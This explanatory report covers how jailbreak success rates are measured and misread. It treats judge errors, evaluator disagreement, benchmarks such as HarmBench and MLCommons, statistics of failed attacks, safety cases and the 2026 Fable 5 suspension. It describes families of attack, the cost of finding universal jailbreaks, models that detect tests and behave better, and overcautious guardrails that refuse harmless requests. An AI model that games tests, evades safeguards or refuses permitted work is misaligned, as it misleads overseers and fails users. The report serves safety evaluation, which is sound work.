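Even a carefully counted rate is misleading if the requests don't represent the harm in question. Chu and colleagues wrote ten requests for each of 16 kinds of content that AI companies' policies restrict. One of the "adult content" requests asks for tips on using adult dating apps, and a helpful answer does not seem to break any of those policies.

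Chu and colleagues reported that jailbreaks succeeded on political activities more than 80% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's ban. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests on political activities against the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. They judged that answering would clearly break the policy in one case, clearly not in two, and arguably in seven. Several requests ask whether the model *can* do something forbidden, such as write campaign material for particular groups. When Llama 3 replied that it could help and asked for details, it had not yet written any such material. It refused the one request that was clearly forbidden. On this reading, most of the successes that Chu and colleagues reported may have been acceptable answers.

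The same problem affects comparisons between subjects. If the requests about one subject are blatant and those about another are mild, the model will seem weaker on the second subject. In the *Nature Communications* experiment, replies about cybercrime received top harm scores more often than replies about drugs. Each subject had only ten requests, so the difference might reflect the requests as much as the models.

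### What a judge's errors do to the rate

Two rates describe a judge's errors. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge marks as successes. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of real failures that it marks as successes.

Suppose a test has N attempts and the true rate is a. There are then a × N real successes, of which the judge marks TPR × a × N. There are (1 − a) × N real failures, of which it wrongly marks FPR × (1 − a) × N. Adding the two and dividing by N gives the rate that the tester should expect to see:

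expected rate = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

This formula applies to tests with one attempt per goal. Chouldechova and colleagues use it to show how a judge can make two equally safe systems look different. In their example, attacks succeed half the time on both systems, and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. The expected rates are nevertheless 46% and 60%. Only one pair of error rates fits each figure:

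| | System A | System B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True rate | 50% | 50% |
| Judge's true-positive rate | 76% | 90% |
| Judge's false-positive rate | 16% | 30% |
| Judge's overall accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Expected rate | 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 46% | 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 60% |

The judge counts System B's answers as successful attacks more readily than System A's. Reporting that the judge is 80% accurate, whether overall or on each system, wouldn't reveal this.

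A tester who knows the two error rates can reverse the calculation:

a = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For System A this gives (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60, or 50%, and for System B it also gives 50%. But the tester has to estimate the error rates separately for each system by having people label a sample of its answers.

#### Low rates and many attempts

False positives matter most when real successes are rare, as they now are for the best-protected models. Suppose a judge catches 90% of real successes and wrongly counts 2% of failures as successes. If the true success rate is 1%, the expected measured rate is about 2.9%, and more than two thirds of the recorded successes are false positives. If the developer then cuts the true rate tenfold, to 0.1%, the expected measured rate falls only to about 2.1%, a drop of about a quarter.

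Repeated attempts magnify the effect of judge errors. If a model never gives a harmful answer but the judge wrongly flags 1% of its answers at random, a tester who allows 392 attempts per request will record a success rate of 98%, by the same calculation as before. Real judges tend to err on the same sorts of answer rather than at random, so the true effect is probably smaller, but it still raises best-of-many rates. Tests of agents can avoid most of the problem if a program checks what the agent did, as in Google's tests of whether Gemini sent out private data.

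Judges do make more errors on some models than on others. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which two judges often mistook a particular safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, which rarely happened with other models. In the same study, a judge that followed fixed rules put the success rate at 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a judge based on ChatGPT put them at 64% and 36%, reversing the order. Attacks can also affect the judge. Strings of nonsense added to a request sometimes make the target produce nonsense, which some judges count as a success.

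### Eight evaluators and the same answers

*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, November 2026) directly tested how much the judge matters. It first reviewed 76 papers on red teaming, 66 of which reported an attack success rate. Only five of the 76 developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or left it to the evaluator they used.

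The researchers then applied eight evaluators from these papers to the same answers. They used GCG to attack Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B with the 520 requests in AdvBench, a widely used set. The first author labelled all 1,040 answers by hand and found 48 successes. The table shows the success rate according to each evaluator and, for both models combined, how its decisions differed from the human labels.

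| Evaluator | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Successes missed | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human labels | 4.2% | 5.0% | | |
| List of refusal phrases | 6.7% | 6.3% | 7 | 27 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 6.7% | 5.8% | 3 | 20 |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% | 21 | 6 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% | 35 | 45 |
| GPT-4o, scale of 1 to 5, no criteria | 4.6% | 4.6% | 16 | 16 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, no criteria | 4.4% | 5.2% | 10 | 12 |
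| GPT-4o, scale of 0 to 10, with criteria | 6.3% | 6.2% | 7 | 24 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, with criteria | 4.4% | 4.6% | 9 | 8 |

The lowest and highest rates, 1.9% and 7.7%, are both for the same Llama 3 answers, so the fourfold difference comes entirely from the evaluators. All eight evaluators rejected 918 of the 1,040 answers, but they disagreed on 112, which included 39 of the 48 human-labelled successes.

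#### Which model was weaker

Llama 2 and Llama 3 were about equally vulnerable according to the human labels. The HarmBench classifier rated Llama 2 as more vulnerable (4.4% against 1.9%), while OpenAI Moderation rated Llama 3 as more vulnerable (7.7% against 3.5%). The difference under OpenAI Moderation was statistically significant, but the difference under HarmBench was not after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

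Error rates calculated from Wan and colleagues' counts differ between the two models much as they do in the invented example of Systems A and B. The HarmBench classifier caught 17 of the 22 labelled successes on Llama 2 (77%) but only 10 of the 26 on Llama 3 (38%). Of the 16 it missed on Llama 3, 14 were answers to requests for misinformation, such as fake news. OpenAI Moderation wrongly flagged about 2% of Llama 2's failed attacks and about 7% of Llama 3's. Nearly all its false alarms on Llama 3 were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs and other weapons. It scores the answer without the request, and it flagged refusals that named the weapon.

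But some of the disagreement reflects different ideas of harm. When asked for fake news, Llama 3 wrote an absurd story about pirates who demand a victim's underwear. Two evaluators flagged it for violence, and two others treated it as a parody. Wan and colleagues distinguish doing what the request asked from producing something that could hurt someone, and their guideline uses both criteria. For weapons or hacking, an answer with steps towards the goal counts as a success even if the steps wouldn't work. A model that agreed to explain how to make a bomb but gave a recipe for a sauce had not met the goal. Fake news counts only if it could plausibly do harm.

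The cutoff on a rating scale also affects the success rate. The GPT-4o judge scored answers from 1 to 5, and the rate was 4.6% when scores of 3 and above counted as successes but 1.3% when only a 5 did. Hagendorff and colleagues counted only the top score, so a study with a lower cutoff could report a much higher rate for the same conversations.

#### One annotator

One person assigned the human labels, following a guideline written after a pilot round. With only 48 successes, a second annotator who disagreed about ten of them could noticeably change the error counts and which evaluator ranks best. Wan and colleagues therefore treat the labels as one reference point rather than the truth. Neither the spread between 1.9% and 7.7% nor the disagreement over which model is weaker depends on the labels.

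The experiment also used old, small models and a reduced version of GCG, so success was rare and a few answers could change a rate substantially. The researchers also tested a different attack, which edits the model's internals to remove its refusals. It was far stronger than GCG under every evaluator, but the estimated gap ranged from 58 to 91 percentage points. A crude judge may be good enough to detect a difference of that size, but not to rank two models that are a few points apart. For close comparisons, Wan and colleagues suggest reporting results under more than one evaluator, along with the judge's prompt, version and cutoff.

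### What shared benchmarks hold constant

Benchmarks can remove some of this variation by giving every tester the same materials. Three from 2024 are still widely used. HarmBench provides a set of harmful requests and a classifier to judge the answers, and standardises how much text each target may write. JailbreakBench also requires testers to specify the attacker's access, such as whether the attacker can see inside the model. StrongREJECT provides a single evaluator designed to give little credit to "empty" jailbreaks, in which the model agrees to help but offers nothing useful.

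In early 2024, developers could largely choose which safety tests to report. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) noted in *HELM Safety* that researchers had published 102 safety benchmarks since 2018, but only 12 had been used to evaluate leading models by March 2024. They ran HarmBench and four other benchmarks on 24 models, so that readers could at least compare the models on the same tests.

Using a common judge makes results easier to reproduce, but it also means that everyone shares the judge's errors. Two teams using the HarmBench classifier would probably agree that Llama 3 resisted GCG better than Llama 2, but Wan and colleagues' labels suggest that both would be wrong. The limit on text length may hide a similar problem. HarmBench introduced it after finding that success rates fell when targets wrote longer answers. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that adding text to the end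 of a harmful answer shouldn't normally make it harmless, and suspect that the judge's error rates change with length.

#### The MLCommons benchmark

MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, has tried to build a common standard for jailbreak tests. Version 0.5, a 2025 draft, tests each system twice, first with hazardous requests from AILuminate, MLCommons' existing safety benchmark, and then with versions of those requests altered by known jailbreak techniques. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* calls the drop in the safety score from the first test to the second the resilience gap.

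The average drop was 19.81 percentage points among 39 text models and 25.27 points among five systems that also accept images. According to MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, 29 of the text models lost one grade under attack, six lost two, and four kept their grade. None scored above "Good", the middle of five grades. MLCommons doesn't name the models, so buyers can't use the results to choose between products.

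The same evaluator marks both rounds, which removes some of the judge's bias. If its error rates are the same in both, the false positives partly cancel when one rate is subtracted from the other:

expected gap = (TPR − FPR) × (true rate under attack − true rate without attack)

If the judge has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 10%, a true gap of 25 points appears as 20. The benchmark understates the gap by the same factor for every system on which the judge has those error rates.

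The cancellation fails if the attack also makes the judge less accurate. Suppose an attack leaves the true rate at 10% but makes the target's answers so odd that the judge's false-positive rate doubles from 10% to 20%. The observed rate rises from 18% to 27%, so the system appears to have a nine-point resilience gap even though the true rate did not change.

MLCommons ran into this difficulty itself, and acknowledges in its answers to common questions about version 0.5 that the evaluator's error rates are "not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions". The next version, 0.7, came out in February 2026 as a method without scores, and MLCommons (2026) stated that it was not a benchmark release. In *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026) explain that they had not yet analysed how reliable the judge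 was on each type of attack, and that publishing a ranking without that analysis would risk misleading readers.

Version 0.7 instead classifies attacks. Its four main families are small changes to the wording, encodings and unusual formats, open appeals such as role-play, and requests that have been split up or reordered. Each attack belongs to exactly one category. The classification matters because the overall success rate depends on the mix of attacks. A model that resists role-play but not encodings will look safe on a benchmark that is mostly role-play, and may seem to get worse if the next edition has more encodings. Separate results for each family would show that the model hadn't changed.

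MLCommons had planned version 1.0 for the first quarter of 2026, with judge reliability reported for each family of attacks. In June its website still listed version 0.5 as the draft release. Postponing the scores was probably right, since a public ranking from a judge with unknown biases could do more harm than a few months without a ranking.

### What adaptive attackers leave open

The MLCommons benchmark covers only single messages. Maple and colleagues also exclude prompt injection through tools or documents, and attacks that rely mainly on social engineering. Cisco (2026), which sells AI security products, argues that widely used benchmarks such as HarmBench and AILuminate understate the risk from attackers who keep refining their approach. This criticism applies more to a fixed set of prompts than to HarmBench's list of goals, which testers can also give to an adaptive attacker, as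 Panfilov and colleagues did with PAIR and other methods.

But once the attacker adapts, two targets no longer face the same attacks. The tester can let the messages differ and keep the procedure constant: the attacking model, its harness, its budget and its information about the defence. In Chouldechova and colleagues' terms, these are all part of the conditions. The results then apply only to that attacker. Based on *Jailbreak Foundry*'s results, a benchmark that included only TAP would have rated GPT-5.1 as perfectly safe, although other attacks succeeded against it.

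Even equal budgets can be hard to define. A limit of 100 messages favours an attacker that uses a lot of compute on each one, while a limit of $100 favours one that sends many cheap messages. If two systems respond differently to these two kinds of attacker, the choice of limit can decide which system appears safer.

Attackers also improve. If a benchmark keeps the same attacking model for years, its results stay comparable but become less relevant to current threats. If it switches to a better attacker, a higher success rate may reflect only that change. Franco's comparison of Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 has this problem. Testing the old target again with the new attacker would separate the attacker's effect from the target's, as long as the old target is still available.

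FAR.AI's leaderboard measures how much it costs to find a reliable jailbreak, rather than how often attacks succeed on a fixed budget. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), its testers tried to get help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks from four leading models under identical conditions. They found reliable jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each, but not for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Cost is a natural unit here because the testers can use whatever works best on each model, as a real attacker would. But it also depends on what the testers already know, as does UK AISI's count of expert hours. If they don't find a reliable jailbreak, there is no cost to report, only evidence that their efforts weren't enough.

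### Why wrongful refusals belong beside the rate

A chatbot that replied to every message with an apology would have an attack success rate of 0%, but it would be useless. Developers don't go that far, but they can lower the rate by making a guardrail stricter, which also makes it block more harmless requests. PIGuard and Anthropic's prototype classifiers both had this problem.

A comparison of attack success rates is also incomplete without the rates at which the systems wrongly refuse harmless requests, because a lower attack success rate may come with more wrongful refusals. Suppose attacks succeed 2% of the time against one system and 1% against another, but the first wrongly refuses 1% of harmless requests and the second 15%. If 1,000 of a million requests are attacks, the second system prevents ten more harmful answers and refuses about 140,000 more harmless requests. That could be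 worthwhile if the ten answers would help someone build a biological weapon, but clearly not if they would only be rude poems.

Research papers rarely evaluate how useful the model's answers are. Of the 76 that Wan and colleagues reviewed, only three did. Some public benchmarks do test for unnecessary refusals. *HELM Safety* included XSTest, which checks whether models refuse safe requests that sound dangerous. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (1 December 2026) introduced an index that measures how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. The index combines four public tests with a new test of whether models still refuse harmful requests under common jailbreak techniques.

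A single index makes models easy to rank, but a lax model and an overcautious one can get similar totals. A hospital and a children's game company would weigh laxness and overcaution differently, so both would want to see the two scores separately.

Comparing refusal rates takes the same care as comparing attack success rates. The result depends on which harmless requests the tester chose, because a model may refuse almost nothing in ordinary traffic and still refuse many questions from nurses about overdoses. It also depends on what the tester counts as a refusal. A benchmark that searches for apologies would record no refusal when Claude Fable 5's classifiers pass a harmless question to Opus 4.8, even though the user didn't get an answer from the model they asked.

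## What it shows when an attack fails

Testers often find no successful attacks against the best-protected models. FAR.AI's testers, for example, found no reliable jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. This result could come from a strong guardrail or a weak test. To tell which, a reader needs to know how likely a badly protected system would be to pass the same test.

### The bound for zero successes

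If a system gives a harmful answer in a fraction p of independent trials, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the highest harm rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, known as the 95% upper bound:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand set out this approximation, called the rule of three, in a medical journal in 1983. If none of the 520 requests in AdvBench gets a harmful answer, the bound is 0.57%, or about one in 174. A system at that rate would give more than 5,000 harmful answers to a million similar requests.

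Testing can easily miss a low rate of harmful answers. A system with a true rate of 0.1% has a 59% chance of getting through 520 prompts without a harmful answer. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 3,000 prompts, or 299 if the true rate is 1%.

### How far a clean run should change someone's mind

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean run should reassure someone who doesn't know whether a system is risky. The calculation compares two hypotheses. Under the first, the system is the riskier kind, with harm rate p. Under the second, it is a safer kind with half that rate. The strength of the evidence is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if the system is riskier divided by its probability if the system is safer. For n clean prompts:

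likelihood ratio = [(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^n

Multiplying the earlier odds that the system is the riskier kind by this ratio gives the new odds. At a harm rate of 1%, each clean prompt multiplies the odds by 0.99/0.995, or about 0.995. After 138 clean prompts the ratio is 0.5, which lowers a 50% chance that the system is the riskier kind to one in three. At a harm rate of 0.1%, 520 clean prompts give a ratio of only 0.77, which lowers the chance from 50% to about 44%.

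The number of clean prompts needed grows about tenfold each time the harm becomes ten times rarer:

| Change in the odds of the riskier system | Harm rate 1% | Harm rate 0.1% | Harm rate 0.01% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Halved | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| Cut tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| Cut a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

The right row depends on how bad a mistake would be. A regulator who starts at even odds and considers releasing an unsafe system a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay needs the last row. Kaur takes 100,000 prompts as a practical limit. A clean run of that length can't halve the odds if the riskier system's harm rate is below about one in 72,000. For harms that rare, Kaur recommends relying on other kinds of evidence instead of building larger benchmarks.

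Kaur also compares a clean run with a run that contains one harmful answer, measuring the evidence from each in bits, where one bit doubles or halves the odds. At a harm rate of 1% and 520 prompts, the clean run carries 3.78 bits and the run with one harmful answer 2.77, so Kaur correctly calls the clean run the stronger evidence. Readers could easily miss that both runs favour the safer system, because the riskier system would give about five harmful answers in 520 prompts and the safer one two or three. At a rate of 0.1%, a run with one harmful answer favours the riskier system and is stronger evidence than a clean run, at 0.63 bits to 0.38.

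Failed attacks cannot prove that a system is unable to give a harmful answer, however many attacks testers try, whereas a harmful answer that testers can reproduce proves that the system is able to give it, however often it occurs.

### When the attacker adapts

Kaur extends the method to attackers that adapt by counting whole campaigns instead of prompts. Let q₁ be the chance that a campaign succeeds against the riskier system, and q₀ the chance that it succeeds against the safer one. A failed campaign then has this likelihood ratio:

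(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)

If an attacker would break the riskier system 90% of the time and the safer one 10% of the time, a failed campaign is one ninth as likely against the riskier system (0.1/0.9), so a single failure gives 3.17 bits of evidence that the system is the safer one. A fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to provide as much evidence at a harm rate of 0.1%.

The table applies the formula to four attackers, using invented rates to show how the formula behaves. Kaur doesn't offer such figures as estimates for any real attacker.

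| Success on the riskier system | Success on the safer system | Bits per failed campaign | Failed campaigns needed to cut the odds tenfold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 10% | 3.17 | 2 |
| 50% | 10% | 0.85 | 4 |
| 90% | 85% | 0.58 | 6 |
| 90% | 90% | 0 | No number is enough |

A high attack success rate is useful only if the attacker does much worse against a system that is safe enough, because an attacker that breaks nearly everything can't help a developer decide which system to release. The attacker that succeeds half the time is therefore a better test than the one with rates of 90% and 85%.

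Whether an attack fails can depend on its budget. UK AISI's experts broke one of the two models that Davies compared in minutes and the other in hours, so a one-hour campaign by that team would probably distinguish the models well. The team would probably fail on both in one minute and break both in a month.

Zero bits means only that the failure doesn't favour either hypothesis. If an attacker normally breaks 90% of both kinds of system, the chance that it fails five times in a row is one in 100,000 under either hypothesis. When that happens, the tester should suspect that the system is harder to break than under either hypothesis, or that something is wrong with the attacker.

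### Whether the assumptions hold

#### Independent trials

Benchmark prompts often come in families that share a template, and a system that refuses one prompt in a family will probably refuse the others. Kaur's rough correction for this divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average family size and ρ is the correlation between answers within a family. With families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so AdvBench's 520 prompts would count as about 153 independent ones.

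Adaptive attacks make overcounting even easier. An expert who sends a hundred messages, each based on the last reply, has run one trial. Kaur thinks people are most likely to misuse the method by counting these messages as a hundred trials. A second trial must carry nothing over from the first and must use a different operator or random seed.

Rerunning an AI attacker with a new seed may not give independent evidence. Suppose the attacker knows one trick, which always works on 90% of riskier systems and 10% of safer ones and never works on the rest. One failed campaign gives a likelihood ratio of one ninth, or 3.17 bits. Every later campaign against that system would also fail, so five failures still carry 3.17 bits. The formula for independent campaigns would give 15.85 bits and cut the odds that the system is riskier by a factor of about 59,000. Real attackers fall somewhere between complete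 repetition and independence, but those trained by reinforcement learning tend to repeat the first trick that works. Using several different attackers would probably add more evidence than rerunning one.

#### Known success rates

A tester can estimate q₁ with a positive control, a system known to have the weakness being tested for. Kaur found that developers routinely build models that could serve as positive controls but almost never publish how often their attacks succeed on those models.

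The *AI Security Leaderboard* contains something close to a positive control. FAR.AI's software tried the same 1,000 random combinations of known jailbreak techniques on four models, and found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI calls a jailbreak universal if it works on more than 75% of requests in at least one dangerous subject. These results show that the search can find weak guardrails, so its failure against Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is informative. But this control is easy to pass, and it doesn't show whether the search would find a subtler weakness. FAR.AI also left out attacks that adapt to the target's replies. Its AI judge missed 23.6% of the jailbreaks that people confirmed in a validation sample, which makes it easier for a model to get a clean result.

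The other rate, q₀, is harder to estimate because it requires a system that everyone agrees is safe enough. In Nasr and colleagues' contest, the search program's q₁ was about 69% for scenarios that people can break, but the human attackers broke every scenario, so the contest provides no estimate of q₀. If a tester knows only an upper bound on q₀, using that bound gives a cautious estimate of the strength of the evidence.

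#### Systems that behave the same when tested

A model that detects a test may behave better than it would in normal use. The attack's success rate on a positive control then overstates how well the attack would expose that model, and a failed attack deserves less weight than the formula gives it. Adding prompts doesn't solve this if the model detects the test early and behaves well from then on, because the later results all depend on that one detection.

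The test prompts may also differ from what the system will face. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user messages. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real messages. Some difference is expected, because most of those messages were ordinary use and the benchmarks are supposed to resemble attacks. Kaur notes that no large public collection of real attacks exists for comparison.

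Treating harm as a rate can be misleading for guardrails, because a determined attacker looks for one jailbreak that works and then reuses it. A system could refuse 99.99% of the prompts in any benchmark and still give that attacker everything they ask for. Constitutional Classifiers held up well against 3,700 hours of human effort before an automated search found another way past them.

### Getting more information from failed attacks

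A prompt that fails once may succeed if the tester sends it often enough. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) used this to predict risks too rare to appear in a small test. The researchers estimated the probability p that each prompt would produce a harmful answer, then converted it to a score, −ln(−ln p). Among the riskiest prompts, the score rose almost in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of prompts. The researchers fitted a line to the ten highest scores and extended it to much larger numbers of prompts.

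In tests on Claude models from 2024, researchers used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000 prompts. For misuse, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The method assumes that attackers don't adapt and that later prompts resemble the test prompts, so it suits ordinary traffic better than a determined attacker.

Estimating a very small p by brute force takes thousands of samples per prompt. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce this with importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity to make an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often. They then sample answers from the unsafe version and correct for the change:

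estimated probability = average of [h × P(original writes the answer) / P(unsafe version writes the answer)]

Here h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one. If the unsafe version is a thousand times as likely as the original to write a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a success. With 500 samples, the method can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000, at which ordinary sampling would produce one harmful answer in 10,000 tries on average.

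Kaur leaves open whether a method can avoid needing ten times as many trials for a harm that is ten times rarer. Importance sampling can do this for a given prompt, but it requires access to the model's internals, which outside testers rarely have. The experiments also used small open-weight models without separate safeguard classifiers. The method can't estimate the risk from a jailbreak that nobody has thought of.

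### Turning effort into an estimate of risk

Evaluators can also interpret a failed attack by asking how much effort went into it and whether a real misuser would put in more. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (February 2025) recommend that a developer first state what its safeguards must prevent and which attackers they must stop. The developer should then describe the safeguards, gather evidence that they work, plan regular reassessments, and explain why all this is sufficient. The evidence can include human red teaming, fixed tests and automated tests that use AI, and third parties should gather or review it.

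The principles do not specify how much resistance is enough. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to work this out. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The paper's example concerns novices, people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who want to cause large-scale harm.

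The developer gives a red team a set of harmful requests and records how many each member gets answered over time. The developer doesn't ban accounts during the test, because repeated bans would interrupt the work, but adds the delay each ban would have caused. A second team estimates that delay by trying to get around the identity checks. The result is a curve showing how much time it takes to get a given number of requests answered. Someone who gets no requests answered in 40 hours still contributes a curve, which stays at zero throughout.

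An uplift model then converts the curve into risk:

expected harm = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts a year, D is the damage from a successful attempt, p(t) is the chance of success after time t, and f(t) describes how long people are willing to keep trying. Guardrails delay success by the time it takes to evade them.

Suppose ten people a year make an attempt. With an unguarded model, anyone who keeps trying for 20 days has a 10% chance of success, and half of them last that long. The expected number of successes is 10 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5 a year, or one every two years. If evading the guardrails takes another 40 days and only one person in twenty would last the full 60, the expected number falls to one every 20 years. Subtracting the risk that would exist without any AI model leaves the risk due to the model.

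This approach doesn't require Kaur's two success rates, but it does require estimates of how many people will try and how soon they will give up, which may be even harder to get. Clymer and colleagues describe their version as "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters". It also assumes that attempts are independent and that the AI model affects only how long they take. They acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false, but argue that developers can choose cautious versions.

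A published jailbreak could suddenly reduce the evasion time to almost nothing. Clymer and colleagues therefore want red teaming to continue after release, with testers free to search the internet and black markets for jailbreaks, and they give the developer a month to respond to a new one. In their simulation, a universal jailbreak took three months to push the risk over the threshold. A month would be too slow for a harm that someone could cause in a few days.

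### Whether an AI attacker's hours can stand in for a person's

Clymer and colleagues define a red team as a group of people, who may use AI models as tools. Replacing these people with an AI attacker would be cheaper, but its running time is not equivalent to the misuser's own time, which is what the uplift model measures. An AI attacker can hold a thousand conversations at once, unattended. If it fails after 1,000 hours of computing, entering 1,000 hours into the model could greatly exaggerate the effort a misuser would need.

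A person might also succeed quickly where the program fails, as people did in nine of Nasr and colleagues' 29 scenarios, so a failed automated attack doesn't establish the minimum effort a person would need. A developer could look for a conversion rate between the program's effort and a person's by running the AI attacker on older systems that experts broke in a known time. But that rate might not hold for a new guardrail, because a defence that is hard for people to break can be easy for a program, or the reverse.

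Recording an automated attacker's own budget avoids the conversion. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) applies survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. It records a failed run as no success within a stated number of strategies, and the results form a curve showing how soon attacks succeed. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) expresses jailbreak risk as a function of computing effort, so readers can compare attacks at the same level of effort.

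FAR.AI uses failed searches to estimate the minimum cost of a successful attack. If none of 1,000 random combinations works reliably, the rule of three implies that at most about 0.3% of such combinations do, so an attacker should expect to try at least 333 of them. Using this kind of calculation, FAR.AI estimates that finding a universal jailbreak, if one exists, would cost more than $14,200 for Claude Fable 5 and the same for GPT-5.6 Sol. The figure is also the same for Grok 4.5 in biology, where the search also found nothing. Because there were no successes to count, the estimate mainly reflects how large and expensive the search was, so it doesn't show that the three guardrails are equally strong.

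The $14,200 figure is also for an attacker who has FAR.AI's software and picks combinations at random. When an experienced red-teamer chose 500 combinations, 385 were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, compared with 63 of the 1,000 random ones. Like the random combinations, the expert's failed against Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which is better evidence of those models' robustness than the random search alone. Even so, $14,200 is less than half of what a novice in Clymer and colleagues' example might have to spend.

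## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and the proposed jailbreak severity scale

A successful attack shows that a guardrail can fail, but people may disagree about how much it matters. In June 2026 the US government and Anthropic disagreed so sharply about one jailbreak that Claude Fable 5 went offline for nearly three weeks. Anthropic then drafted a scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks, which it hopes will give companies and governments a common way to discuss them.

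### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic offered it only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme in which selected organisations use its models to find and fix software flaws. The shared model was very good at hacking. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Mythos took 31 minutes in one test to write an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) for a known Windows vulnerability.

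Before Fable 5's release, the US government, UK AISI, private firms and Anthropic's staff had attacked its safeguards for thousands of hours. None of them found a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). But the safeguards had not stopped every attack. UK AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days, according to Anthropic documentation cited in *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) by CNAS, a US think tank.

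Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a way around the cybersecurity safeguards and told Anthropic. According to Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day. Jassy added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, not only Anthropic's. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

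Accounts of the events of 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and did not explain the threat. The Commerce Department's export-control directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. It barred all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using either model inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had disabled both models for everyone.

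### The arguments over the directive

The directive gave no specific details of the security concern, according to Anthropic. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave a fuller account on social media the next day, summarised in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). Sacks wrote that a trusted partner had broken the guardrails separating Fable 5 from Mythos's unrestricted hacking abilities, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had then refused either to fix the problem or to withdraw the model. In his view, a bypass that lets someone operate a cyberweapon is serious almost by definition. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that a source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the issue.

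The administration treated Anthropic's models differently from others. An official told Axios this was because no other model surpassed the bar that Mythos had set. Tom's Hardware relays a Semafor report that officials suspected a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the White House had not raised this when discussing the jailbreak.

Anthropic objected that the jailbreak was narrow and that other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. It argued that if the government applied this standard to everyone, the standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments". The company accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

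Many security experts took Anthropic's side. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief, organised an open letter asking the government to reverse the directive. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reported more than 40 signatories by the evening of 14 June, and its *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported nearly 150 two days later. The signatories argued that no real risk justified the government's decision to take the best models away from defenders.

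SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* also includes two critics of the letter. Zack Korman, who co-founded an AI security company, thought the letter's statements contradicted each other and noted that most defenders had no access to Mythos anyway. Davi Ottenheimer opposed the directive but accused some signatories of playing down hacking abilities they had earlier presented as a threat.

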